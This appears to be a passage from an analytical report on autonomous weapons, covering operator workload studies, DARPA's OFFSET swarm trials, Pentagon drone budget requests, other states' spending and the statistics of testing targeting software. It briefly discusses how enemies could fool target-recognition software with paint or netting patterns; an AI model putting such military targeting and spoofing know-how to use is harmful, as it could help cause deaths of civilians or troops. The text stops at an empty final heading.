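Whether human approval is practical depends much more on how bunched the decisions are than on how many drones there are. If 1,000 drones each need a 10-second decision within the same 90 seconds, the army needs 112 operators, which is a lot but not impossible. If the same attacks are spread over an hour, the decisions still take 10,000 seconds in total, but four operators can make them while staying just under the 70% limit on time spent deciding. Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare*, a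 commentary from May 2026, therefore goes too far in saying that having a human in the loop becomes "a mathematical impossibility" when a military runs thousands of autonomous systems simultaneously. The claim is true if one person has to approve thousands of attacks at the same moment, but not in general. Each operator also costs money, which gives an army a separate reason to want fewer.

### Experiments with several drones

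Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, tested how delays reduce fan-out. A drone may have to wait for help because the operator is busy with another drone or hasn't noticed the problem, so they add this waiting time to the interaction time in the formula. If drones in the earlier example wait 20 seconds on average, fan-out falls from 7 to 4 (120 ÷ 40 + 1).

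Twelve people took part in their experiment. Nine were active-duty officers or officer trainees and nine had flown aircraft, though none had operated military drones. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each supervised four simulated armed drones on a mission to destroy air defences. They did two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13. The simulation ran several times faster than real time.

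Cummings and Mitchell assigned three participants to each of four versions of the software. The simplest showed the schedule as a table of text. Another drew it as a timeline, and a third also warned of busy periods and recommended changes. The most automated version armed and fired the drones' weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds, which makes it the closest of the four to a weapon whose supervisor can only stop it from acting.

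Most of the delay came from people not noticing when a drone needed them. This caused an average of 264 seconds of waiting, compared with 82 seconds for dealing with problems and 35 seconds for queues. For example, participants forgot to fire at a target and left a drone circling, or let one fly into a danger zone. These lapses made up 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one, so a heavier workload seems to have hurt awareness most.

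Once Cummings and Mitchell included the waiting time, the predicted number of drones per operator in the harder session fell by 36% even with the veto version of the software, where the computer handled most of the work, and by as much as 67% with other versions. Users of the version that recommended schedule changes became absorbed in perfecting the schedule, lost track of the drones, and were not effectively controlling the four they had.

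With only three people per version, the exact percentages could easily be due to chance, and Cummings and Mitchell caution against generalising. Nobody supervised more than four drones, so the capacity figures come from the formula rather than from observing people at their limit. The study measured waiting, not whether operators vetoed the right attacks. Its most useful result is that operators failed to notice problems, because a person who has not noticed a problem will not use her veto, however long the window.

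### The OFFSET swarm trials

Much larger numbers come from OFFSET, a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that tested swarms of small robots in mock towns on US Army training grounds. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can, based on evidence from the programme's final exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

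A single commander wore a virtual reality headset and looked down on a model of the town. The commander gave the robots tasks, such as surveying a building, rather than steering them, and software could choose which robots did each task. The robots planned their own routes and returned when their batteries ran low. The commander could also start large parts of a mission from a plan the team had written beforehand, so a few commands could set dozens of robots moving.

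During twelve shifts, the team estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 were above the threshold for overload (3.1%, though the paper reports 3.2%).

The overload was concentrated in the busiest periods. On 16 November, with distinguished visitors watching, the team planned to send out all 91 physical robots at once and keep as many as possible moving. In the first 35 minutes, it deployed 74, and 16% of the workload estimates were above the threshold. Workload rose when the commander prepared new tasks or tried to free robots that were blocking each other. The longest unbroken overload of the shift lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds. It came a few minutes after most of the visitors had left, while the commander was trying to work out which robots were still active and which needed new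 batteries. As in the earlier simulation, keeping track of the machines was a large part of the difficulty.

The trials are good evidence that one person can direct the movements of a swarm, but very weak evidence that one person can approve or stop attacks by 100 armed drones. The robots recognised enemies and civilians by reading printed tags, which software looked up in a table. Nobody had to make the kind of judgement that supervisors of weapons are mainly needed for, such as whether a blurry figure is carrying a rifle or a shovel.

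The workload figures have problems too. The team's eye tracker did not fit with the headset, so they could not measure visual workload and used an average from an older model instead. This matters because supervising a swarm mostly means watching it. On the other hand, stress raises the heart rate, so some of the overload on the visitors' day may have been nerves.

The only two commanders had both helped to develop the system and used it for several hours a week. Other people changed batteries and acted as safety spotters. The count of 74 robots includes every one that set off at some point, not the number moving at once, and simulated enemy devices soon disabled many of them. The two commanders worked together to control the largest swarm, which had 140 physical and 60 simulated robots. On another day, the wireless network kept failing for the first hour and a half. Such failures may prevent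 a commander from directing robots even when the commander has attention to spare.

The software has presumably improved since 2021, but turning such trials into a working force has been hard. Defense One reports that Replicator, an American programme to field large numbers of cheap drones, never obtained software that could command huge swarms of different types of drone before the Pentagon dissolved it in late 2025.

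### Whether faster opponents force others to follow

The argument from decision speed is that a military with a person in each decision will lose to one without, and so will have to remove the person too. In a 2018 report quoted by Klare, the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, considered it "possible if not likely" that the American military would feel compelled to develop fully autonomous weapons in response to enemy weapons that made a "man in the loop" impractical.

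This is plainly right in some fights. Suppose two groups of armed drones detect each other at the same moment. Both need 5 seconds to aim, but one also waits 10 seconds for approval. The other fires 10 seconds earlier, and if the first shots usually destroy their targets, few of the supervised drones will survive to fire back. Faster missiles also leave defenders less time to decide. In the ship example, a missile that flies at 1,700 metres a second would cut the time for a human decision from 18 seconds to under 3, even if the crew plan for only one interceptor, and no amount of training would make up for the lost time.

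But most of the time in a military operation goes into tasks other than the operator's decision, such as finding the target, moving fuel and ammunition, planning a route, and getting permission from commanders or politicians. Suppose it takes 6 hours from the first report of an enemy launcher to the strike, and the operator's final check takes 30 seconds of that. Removing that check would shorten the operation by 0.14%. In the missile example, by contrast, a 10-second decision takes up about a third of the 29 seconds available. Ukraine's long-range drone missions, which have detailed written plans, are closer to the launcher example.

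This reply weakens as software speeds up the other steps. If better intelligence tools cut the 6 hours to 10 minutes, the same 30-second check takes 5% of the total, and a commander would notice it. But even against a faster opponent, some human checks are less of a disadvantage than others, and an army can speed up its intelligence and logistics without letting weapons choose their own targets. It may also be able to do the check during another step. If a reconnaissance drone is already filming the launcher, an officer can study the video during the attack drone's ten-minute flight, and her approval delays the strike only if she needs longer than that.

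## What states spend on autonomous weapons

The largest sum that people cite is the $54.6 billion the Pentagon requested from Congress in April 2026 for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), an office that tests uncrewed systems and coordinates work on them. The group had received $225.9 million the year before. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026), this is apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office. The request for the entire Marine Corps was $57.2 billion, according to Verkkouutiset's Finnish article *USA näyttää perustavan uuden puolustushaaran*.

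The $54.6 billion is a Pentagon request, and Congress had approved none of it by early December. Much of the money would pay for things that have little to do with weapons choosing their own targets.

### What the $54.6 billion would buy

The request is for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*, $1 billion of it is in the base budget, which Congress votes on every year. The other $53.6 billion, or 98%, depends on a reconciliation bill, a budget bill that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. Jules Hurst, the acting Pentagon comptroller, said that reconciliation money gives the department more choice about when to spend it and suits one-time increases and fast-changing technology.

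Officials have described the purpose of the $53.6 billion only in broad terms. Hurst said it was for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics" (moving supplies while under attack). Another Pentagon official told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that it covered all unmanned efforts, including "procurement, operations and maintenance, training, sustainment, and enabling capabilities". These descriptions include both drones that pilots fly by remote control and drones that pick their own targets. The officials did not say how much would go to each kind, or how much would go to fuel, spare parts and training.

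It is also hard to tell from the budget category how much of the money is for research on autonomy. The Pentagon classed the whole $54.6 billion as research and development, about 16% of the $343.7 billion that the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) lists for research, development and testing. But Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who presented the budget with Hurst, said that the military can buy equipment with research money, though it doesn't usually buy a large lot of any one thing. Hurst said that all the money for drones and defences against them was going into "existing systems and technologies", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*.

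The roughly 240-fold increase from the previous year, from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, is also misleading, because the request put under one office much of what the Pentagon had previously funded elsewhere. In 2026 the department sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems across all the services. The $53.6 billion is still four times that.

Even the factor of four compares one year's money with a sum that the group could take up to five years to spend, according to the official who spoke to Task & Purpose. Spread evenly over five years, the $53.6 billion comes to $10.7 billion a year, less than the Pentagon requested for 2026. The group could also spend it all in two years, at $26.8 billion a year, which is twice the 2026 request. The official expected the group to buy more in the early years. The services may also buy some drones from their own budgets, so none of these figures is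 a reliable annual total.

### How much is for autonomy itself

The 2026 request gives a better idea of what autonomy software costs, because a senior defence official broke it down. DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech included in Pentagon’s 2026* lists these amounts:

- $9.4 billion for "unmanned and remotely-operated aerial vehicles"
- $1.7 billion for autonomous systems on the water
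- $734 million for underwater systems
- $210 million for autonomous ground vehicles

Subtracting these from $13.4 billion leaves at most about $1.4 billion, a tenth of the total, for what the official called "enabling capabilities", which include autonomy software. Software that identifies and chooses targets can account for only part of that, because the category also covers software that lets different machines work together. The price of the vehicles presumably includes some further autonomy work, since they often come with their own software.

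If the Pentagon spent the same share, a tenth, of the $53.6 billion on enabling capabilities, that would be about $5.4 billion. This is a guess, and the true share could be higher, because the new group emphasizes software more than its predecessor did, according to Defense One. One of its projects is to put Hivemind, an AI pilot made by Shield AI, into LUCAS, a cheap American attack drone modelled on Iran's Shahed. However, software that flies a drone doesn't necessarily choose its targets.

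Two other sums often appear next to the $54.6 billion. The Pentagon wanted another $21 billion for munitions, defences against drones, and advanced systems such as drones that accompany fighter jets, which brings the total to Bloomberg's $75 billion. A missile that shoots down drones isn't an autonomous weapon in the sense that worries most people. The reconciliation request also contained $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding to Regular*. That infrastructure can support many kinds of work, so adding this sum to the cost of weapons would be a mistake.

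### What Congress had approved by December 2026

As of 30 November, none of the 12 annual spending bills had become law, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits Still*. A stopgap law funded the government until 11 December, and negotiators were discussing another that would last until late March. Stopgaps generally hold agencies to their existing funding. The group's $225.9 million, prorated for the 72 days from 1 October to 11 December, is about $45 million.

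| Stage | Money for the group | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2026 | $225.9 million | Received |
| 2027 request, base budget | $1 billion | Request only |
| 2027 request, reconciliation | $53.6 billion | Request only |
| House Appropriations Committee | $1 billion | In a bill the committee approved, not law |
| Senate Appropriations Committee | An additional $3 billion | In a bill the committee released, not law |

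*Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its bill, doesn't make clear whether the $3 billion comes on top of the $1 billion the Pentagon requested in the base budget. If it does, and the final law falls between the two bills, the group would get $1 billion to $4 billion, or 2 to 7% of the total request but 4 to 18 times what it received the year before.

The reconciliation bill had little chance by then. President Trump wanted it to include $350 billion for defence. House Republicans proposed $60 billion in July, and the House passed a budget resolution along those lines by two votes, but the Senate did not vote before the midterm elections (Mesa, 2026, *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*). The Democrats then won both chambers and were due to take control in January. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services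 Committee, said the $350 billion bill "is not going to happen" (Defense Daily, *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’*). He thought a version with around $100 billion for defence might have a better chance.

The House appropriators objected to how the Pentagon wanted to raise the money, not to drones themselves, and called its reliance on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. The Senate Appropriations Committee also complained, in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, that nearly a year after Congress passed the previous reconciliation law, the Pentagon had committed only half of the defence money in it. An office that had handled $225.9 million would probably have had even more trouble committing $54.6 billion in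 a year. Defense One points out that it lacked the contracting officers, lawyers and managers to do so.

### From Replicator to the Autonomous Warfare Command

The group replaced Replicator, which the Pentagon started in 2023 to field thousands of cheap drones, mainly for a possible war with China in the Pacific. The Pentagon requested $500 million for Replicator in fiscal year 2025, less than a hundredth of what it later sought for the group.

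Replicator had trouble meeting its targets, and DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, mentions a string of test failures that the Wall Street Journal uncovered in September 2025. Most of the problems Defense One lists were unrelated to the drones' autonomy. The chosen models had technical faults, cost too much, and took too long to build. Some of the systems that companies offered were unfinished or existed only as concepts. Replicator also had no budget line, so officials repeatedly had to move money from elsewhere, and members of Congress complained that they couldn't see the drones' lifetime costs. One of the major failures, the lack of swarm software, involved autonomy.

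In the next reorganisation, on 30 September 2026, Hegseth set up Project Agincourt, a small team that is to prepare the Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027. Owen West, head of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, took leave from that post to run it. The team will recommend how to divide money between programmes, but the Army, Navy and Air Force will probably still do most of the buying, according to the National Law Review. The new command's own budget, if it gets one, may therefore understate what the military spends on drones.

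The president can create the command under existing law, but the Senate must confirm its commander, and the special buying powers Hegseth wants may require legislation. The Senate Armed Services Committee had already proposed a similar command with its own budget line. By early December, however, support in the final defence policy bill looked uncertain, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. Vincent reports that West and his deputy wrote in a memo that Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

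The command's stated goal of "winning the cost exchange" doesn't require full autonomy. Speaking to Task & Purpose, Benjamin Jensen of CSIS described Iran's success as "$100,000 drones destroying multi-million dollar radars". Iran's Shahed drones typically fly to coordinates that a person entered before launch, so they can hit a radar without software that recognises it.

In an October letter, West and his deputy promised that competitions, exercises and combat would decide which systems the military buys in quantity, MeriTalk reports. This approach could favour either fully autonomous or supervised weapons. An exercise with heavy jamming would favour drones that need no operator, especially if the organisers count the targets hit but include no civilian vehicles. An exercise with many decoys and civilian vehicles would probably favour supervised drones, as long as mistakes count against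 the score.

### An expensive drone that keeps its supervisor

The Collaborative Combat Aircraft is a US Air Force programme for jet-powered drones that fly alongside crewed fighters. The drones may carry missiles or sensors, and they fly themselves for much of a mission because the fighter pilot is too busy to steer them. General Atomics and Anduril flew the first prototypes in 2025.

In 2024 the Air Force projected that it would spend roughly $9 billion on the programme over fiscal years 2025 to 2029, though later budgets may have changed that figure. In the April 2026 briefing, Hurst included the aircraft in the $21 billion for munitions, counter-drone technology and advanced systems, but gave no separate figure. The House Armed Services Committee later proposed cutting nearly $137 million from the programme's research funding, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances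 $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*.

Air Force officials have said that a person will still authorise the use of weapons. If they keep to that, the programme is spending billions on aircraft that fly autonomously but need a person's approval to attack, and counting all of it as spending on fully autonomous weapons would greatly overstate that spending. However, the same aircraft might need only new software and a change of policy to attack without approval.

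### China, Russia, Ukraine and Britain

Other countries publish much less, and their figures measure different things.

China publishes a total defence budget but no figure for autonomous weapons, and the total is disputed. For 2024, the official budget was about $230 billion, while the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated China's military spending at $314 billion. The gap is larger than the whole American request for DAWG. Outsiders therefore can't tell from China's published accounts whether it spends very little on autonomous weapons or tens of billions of dollars a year. Chinese companies and research institutes also work on drones and image recognition for civilian customers, which makes it hard to identify which costs are military.

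A large part of Russia's budget is secret, and the best public numbers are about production. President Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that the country had made more than 1.5 million drones in 2024. This is a wartime leader's claim, and he didn't say how many of the drones could choose a target. Ukraine has recovered AI-equipped Molniya drones, which show that Russia is spending something on onboard target recognition, but no one can tell from the wreckage how much.

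Ukraine's defence ministry said in March 2025 that it planned to buy about 4.5 million FPV drones that year for more than 110 billion hryvnias, then about $2.6 billion. The plan left out drones that foreign governments and volunteers paid for. The planned spending was about a twentieth of what the Pentagon requested for DAWG, and nearly all of the drones would need a person to choose the target.

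In 2025 the British government promised more than £4 billion for autonomous systems over the current parliament, which can last until 2029. As in the American request, "autonomous systems" includes much more than weapons that select their own targets. The promise is neither an annual budget nor a set of signed contracts, so dividing it by the number of years would give only a rough estimate of actual annual spending.

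These numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the five countries, because none of them is the amount a country spends on fully autonomous weapons. They include an American budget request that Congress hadn't approved, a Chinese total with no breakdown, a Russian claim about production, a Ukrainian purchasing plan and a British promise.

### Rivalry, foreign wars and domestic motives

Rivalry clearly plays some part in this spending. The Pentagon intended Replicator to counter China, and Senate appropriators justify their bill by citing threats from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. LUCAS is a particularly direct response to a rival, since the United States copied it from an Iranian drone. The copy's first combat use was against Iran in March 2026, according to Verkkouutiset.

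Often, though, officials seem to be learning from other countries' wars rather than matching a rival's purchases. When Whitney explained the drone request, he cited the ability of Ukraine, which isn't a rival of the United States, to fight drones with drones cheaply and in large numbers. A military that sees a cheap weapon work well has reason to buy it even if no competitor is buying more.

Domestic motives explain much of the size and timing of the American request. The official who spoke to Task & Purpose said the group would buy heavily at first and then scale back, to keep production lines open without making too many drones. The same reconciliation package included $113.1 billion to expand and modernise the defence industry, more than twice the money for drones. The Pentagon also had a political reason to ask for so much at once, because Republicans controlled Congress and might lose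 it in November.

Some of the pressure came from Congress. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to authorise a command for autonomous systems, more than three months before Hegseth announced his. The committee wanted to "encourage the Department to adopt the future of warfare", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. The wording sounds more like impatience with a slow bureaucracy than alarm about a particular foreign weapon.

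On this evidence, foreign wars and rivals largely explain why the United States wants so many cheap drones, and domestic politics and industry explain much of why it asked for $54.6 billion in one year. The budgets provide hardly any evidence for or against a race to remove human supervision. Better evidence would be a state sharply increasing its spending on target-selection software, or on testing weapons without a supervisor, soon after a rival fielded one that operates unsupervised. None of the five countries appears to publish figures detailed enough to show such an increase.

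## What reliable autonomy costs to develop, and when it pays

Part prices and the arithmetic of testing are a better guide to what autonomy costs than national budgets, and they point to two very different products. One is crude autonomy, such as a small computer and camera that give a cheap drone terminal guidance. In Ukraine this adds roughly $70 to $1,500 to the cost of a drone. The other is autonomy reliable enough for an army to send a weapon out unsupervised and expect it almost never to attack the wrong thing. Developing it could plausibly cost hundreds of millions of dollars, largely because it is so hard to show that a weapon rarely makes mistakes.

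### Guidance modules in Ukraine

The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes a terminal guidance module, TFL-1, that costs around $70 according to DroneXL (2026), or $100 according to the headline of UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*. In September 2025 the drone maker Vyriy priced a 10-inch FPV drone with the module at 18,500 hryvnias, then about $448. That is an ordinary price for a drone of that size, since vctr.media's *The Hidden Costs of FPV Production* (2026) gives a range of 10,000 to 35,000 hryvnias, depending on the configuration.

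The Fourth Law's chief executive said that the module added roughly 10% to a drone's cost and made strikes two to four times as effective. Defence Matters noted that nobody had published independent test data. The 10% figure also doesn't quite fit the reported prices. It implies that the module accounts for about $41 of the $448 price of a drone fitted with one, but a $70 module would add 19% to the price of the drone without it, and a $100 module would add 29%.

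These discrepancies hardly matter to a buyer. Guidance pays for itself if it increases hits by a larger percentage than it increases cost. If 15 in 100 unguided drones hit their targets, even a module that adds 29% to the price pays for itself once 19 or 20 in 100 hit. The maker claims that guidance at least doubles the hit rate. DroneXL calculates that, if the maker's claims are right, each successful strike becomes roughly 40 to 70% cheaper.

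Some kits cost much more. Auterion (2025), a drone software company, announced that it would send 33,000 guidance kits to Ukraine under a $50 million Pentagon contract, or about $1,515 each if the contract pays for nothing else. Adding such a kit to a $400 drone would multiply the hardware cost by nearly five, so the drone would have to hit nearly five times as often to justify it. LB.ua's *How is a drone's price calculated* (2026) reports prices of $25,000 to $30,000 and $43,000 to $45,000 for two larger Ukrainian models that fly hundreds of kilometres, and the same kit would add only 3 to 6% to those.

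With TFL-1, an operator chooses the target. The same is true of the 50,000 drones with Auterion's guidance that Ukraine began receiving in July 2026 (Rozouvan, 2026, *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine*). But similar hardware can run software that picks targets. The kit that ZIR System showed CSIS is about as big as a bar of soap and can recognise infantry, tanks, trucks and civilian cars. Letting such a kit attack the first tank it recognises would probably add very little to its price.

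The prices also leave out some development costs. According to LB.ua, an authorised institution checks a Ukrainian manufacturer's costs item by item and sets a price range, with profit capped at 25%. The law does not let companies formally count research and development. Ihor Lutsenko, a Ukrainian serviceman who works on aerial reconnaissance, told LB.ua that everyone includes it anyway, because otherwise the business wouldn't be viable. UNITED24 Media reports that TFL-1 took nearly two years to develop, but a $70 price doesn't show how much that work cost.

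### Civilian technology as a subsidy

Crude autonomy is cheap mainly because civilian customers have already paid for most of it. Skydio first wrote its tracking software for consumer drones that filmed athletes, and later adapted it for military use. ZIR System builds on ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot, and trained its recognition software on public data. The Nvidia computers in Russia's Molniya drones are also commercial products. CSIS found that Ukrainian engineers also save money by training small models on small sets of images, so the software can run on cheap chips.

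The same goes for the aircraft. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* contrasts American Predators and Reapers, which cost tens of millions of dollars each, with the off-the-shelf drones that Ukraine bought in huge numbers. Boulanin and Verbruggen put small drones in the category with the lowest barriers to entry, within reach of almost any state and even a lone terrorist. They thought only a handful of states could afford large stealth drones, whose parts have few civilian uses.

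This subsidy has a drawback for governments. In Chatham House's *Disruption Anticipated* (2018), Mary Cummings warned that AI expertise was moving from the military to commercial companies, and that governments without enough experts of their own might end up with unsafe weapons. A ministry can buy a module without understanding it, but it needs experts to check the maker's claims.

Civilian money also pays for developing only some of the abilities a weapon needs. Carmakers have spent heavily on software that recognises trucks and pedestrians in traffic. They have much less reason to train it to tell an army truck from a farmer's truck or to find a tank under a net, and it rarely has to recognise people who are deliberately disguised.

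### What an unsupervised weapon needs

An operator who has already seen the target can make do with a poor camera. If software has to choose the target, it needs a good enough picture in fog, in snow and at night, which may mean adding a thermal camera or radar. It also needs a computer that can analyse 30 or more frames a second, each with millions of pixels. Skydio's X10D, a reconnaissance drone, carries a thermal camera and six navigation cameras, but it is designed to return and be reused. A one-way attack drone destroys its sensors when it hits the target, so its owner has to buy a new set for each strike.

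Developing reliable autonomy also requires labelled data. CSIS describes how a team in Ukraine's defence ministry built a large collection of labelled battlefield images. People had to mark the vehicles by hand following common rules, and the ministry had so few staff for this that volunteers and private companies helped. The team set aside other images to test the software, such as pictures of a Russian tank in different colours, in a bush, or under an anti-drone net.

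Such data can lose their value quickly. The team began with footage from fixed cameras along Ukrainian roads. When Russian forces retreated from the north of the country in 2022, that footage and the models trained on it became much less useful. The team then had to work with drone footage, which showed the same vehicles at other angles and sizes.

Software needs upkeep as well. Fitting ZIR System's kit to a new type of drone takes several weeks to a month. Ukrainian companies encrypt their software because an enemy who recovers a drone can copy the hardware within weeks. Boulanin and Verbruggen point out that a military may save money on operators and then spend it on engineers, new training courses and supply chain changes.

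All this can be expensive, and at the end the army has a weapon but doesn't know how often it will attack the wrong target.

### Why testing costs so much

Suppose a weapon has a probability *p* of making a serious mistake each time it is used. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others, the probability of no mistakes in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who has seen *n* clean trials can ask how large *p* could be before such a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance. That means solving

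(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate, *p*, is approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

One hundred trials without a failure support a claim that the weapon fails less than about 3% of the time. Claiming a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 requires about 3,000 such trials, and a rate below 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000. Even if none of the ten drones in the reported "Terminator mode" attack had made a mistake, their failure rate could still have been as high as 26%.

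At a hypothetical $5,000 each, 30,000 live trials would cost $150 million, and at 50 a day they would take 600 days. These are minimums, because they assume the weapon never fails. If it fails once, the tester needs about 47,400 trials to make the same claim. If engineers fix the fault by changing the software, strictly speaking they have a new weapon and must start testing again.

Testing can outgrow every other cost because an army needs ten times as many trials to prove a failure rate ten times lower. By comparison, better cameras might double the price of a drone, and more data might take another year of work.

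In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock made the same calculation for self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars had no higher a rate, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. They concluded that test drives alone could not show that the cars were safe. Injuries and crashes are far more common than deaths, so a few million miles would be enough to check those rates.

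An army can find out fairly cheaply how often its drone misses a tank. Measuring how often the drone attacks a school bus is much harder, partly because each trial has to give it a chance to make that mistake. Flying it 30,000 times over a range with only old tanks on it would provide no evidence about buses.

Simulation is the obvious way to run many trials, but a clean record shows only that the weapon rarely fails in the simulator, which covers only the situations its designers thought of. In an invented example, 12 types of vehicle, 6 kinds of weather, 4 seasons, 5 times of day, 10 backgrounds and 5 kinds of camouflage make 72,000 combinations, before anyone adds a second vehicle or a passer-by. Boulanin and Verbruggen call this growth in combinations the state-space explosion problem. They also describe an alternative, which is to prove mathematically that the software is correct. Such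 a proof would cover every case, but it becomes impractical for complex systems. It would also need a mathematical definition of how a tank looks from above when it is half hidden by trees, and nobody has one.

American officials have reached similar conclusions. Boulanin and Verbruggen quote a 2010 report by the office of the US Air Force's chief scientist, which found that engineers could already build highly autonomous systems, but that officials could certify only fairly low levels of autonomy because of "the lack of suitable V&V methods". V&V, or verification and validation, means checking that a system meets its specification and does what its users need. In 2015 a Pentagon working group found that traditional methods, which try to check a system in every possible condition, become less adequate as autonomous systems get more complex. Simulators have presumably improved since then,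 but the number of failure-free trials needed to support a given reliability claim has not changed.

A supervised weapon can meet the same overall standard with far fewer trials. If the software alone makes a mistake in fewer than one in 1,000 attacks, and the operator catches nine out of ten of those mistakes, the combined rate is below one in 10,000. The army then needs about 3,000 software trials without a mistake instead of 30,000, plus a few hundred staged mistakes to measure how many the operator catches. This works only if the operator does catch nine in ten, including mistakes the software makes with high confidence.

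Supervised weapons could also supply some of the missing trials. The software could record which target it would have attacked while an operator makes the real decision. A force that flies 100,000 drones a month could log 30,000 such choices in nine days. Someone would still have to find out what each target really was, which is difficult when the drone has exploded behind enemy lines.

### An enemy who changes the conditions

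The 3/*n* rule assumes that the weapon will meet the same mix of situations in war as in the trials. This assumption is less safe for a weapon than for a self-driving car, because an enemy has every reason to look for situations that the testers left out.

A weapon could pass 30,000 trials without a failure and still be fooled 10% of the time by a pattern of paint or netting that the enemy finds later. If it encountered this pattern on 5% of its missions, it would fail on at least 0.5% of them, which is 50 times the rate that the trials seemed to rule out. The testers' arithmetic would be correct, but their trials could hardly have included a pattern that didn't exist yet.

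An enemy may want an autonomous weapon to make mistakes. Senator Gallego's office (2026) warned Hegseth in a June letter that adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded American weapons into killing civilians or friendly troops in an allied country, so that the ally would restrict American use of its bases. A weapon that made such mistakes by accident only once in 10,000 attacks might make them much more often if an enemy were deliberately causing them.

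Developers usually respond to a new trick by updating the software. Collecting the data can be quick. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that listens for aircraft and missiles, needs about a week to record enough of a new type of drone. Installing an update to TFL-1 takes minutes, according to UNITED24 Media. But after a substantial change, the earlier clean trials are no longer good evidence about the new version. Lutsenko told LB.ua that Ukrainian manufacturers very rarely go a whole year without upgrading their products. With four updates a year and the hypothetical $5,000 a trial, repeating all 30,000 trials after each update would cost $600 million a year, and the 600 days of testing would be far from over when the next update arrived.

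In practice, testers would repeat only the trials that a change seemed likely to affect. This is sensible, but the effects of a change to a neural network are hard to predict. The problem is worst for weapons that keep learning in use. A commentary in Homeland Security Newswire argues that certification covers only certain conditions at a certain time, so approval of such a weapon means less the more it changes afterwards.

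### A break-even example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fully autonomous weapon costs $500 million more to develop than a supervised version, but saves $5,000 per mission because it needs no operators. The army would recover the extra development cost after 100,000 missions ($500 million ÷ $5,000).

Suppose the autonomous version also adds a 1-in-10,000 chance per mission of an error that costs $20 million, such as destroying a friendly aircraft. Such errors cost an average of $2,000 a mission ($20 million ÷ 10,000), so the saving falls to $3,000 and the army needs about 167,000 missions to break even.

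| Added chance of a $20 million error (invented numbers) | Average cost per mission | Remaining saving per mission | Missions to recover $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $5,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 | About 167,000 |
| 1 in 5,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 | 500,000 |
| 1 in 4,000 | $5,000 | $0 | Never |

Autonomy is a reasonable investment at an error rate of 1 in 10,000 but never pays for itself at 1 in 4,000, a difference too small to notice in a few hundred trials. After 1,000 trials without an error, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. Errors would then cost $60,000 a mission, 12 times what the army saves on operators. An army that skips most of the testing therefore doesn't know whether it is saving money.

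The $5,000 saving would be realistic only for some weapons. Boulanin and Verbruggen note that flying a single military drone typically takes several people, so removing the crew of a large aircraft could save a lot. The saving could be much smaller for a small drone. If an operator costs $60,000 a year and approves 3,000 attacks in that time, both invented figures, each approval costs $20. At that rate, removing the operator would pay back $500 million only after 25 million attacks. A $20 million error would cancel the saving if it happened more than once in a million attacks, and proving a lower rate would take 3 million trials without an error. A small drone's errors would usually do less damage, but a $200,000 error would still cancel the saving if it happened once in 10,000 attacks.

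Supervision has running costs, including pay, training and radio equipment, and they grow with each extra operator. On cheap drones, automated guidance can remove much of this cost while still leaving the choice of target to a person. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use self-guided drones in half an hour to a day, whereas flying by hand used to require extensive practice.

Ukraine also cares more about its shortage of soldiers than about money. The officials who spoke to CSIS wanted to take soldiers out of direct combat because Russia has many more of them. An army that cannot find another operator at any wage may accept an autonomous weapon that costs more than it saves in a calculation like this one. It might equally move its operators further from the front and have each of them handle more drones.

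### Scale, exports and shortcuts in testing

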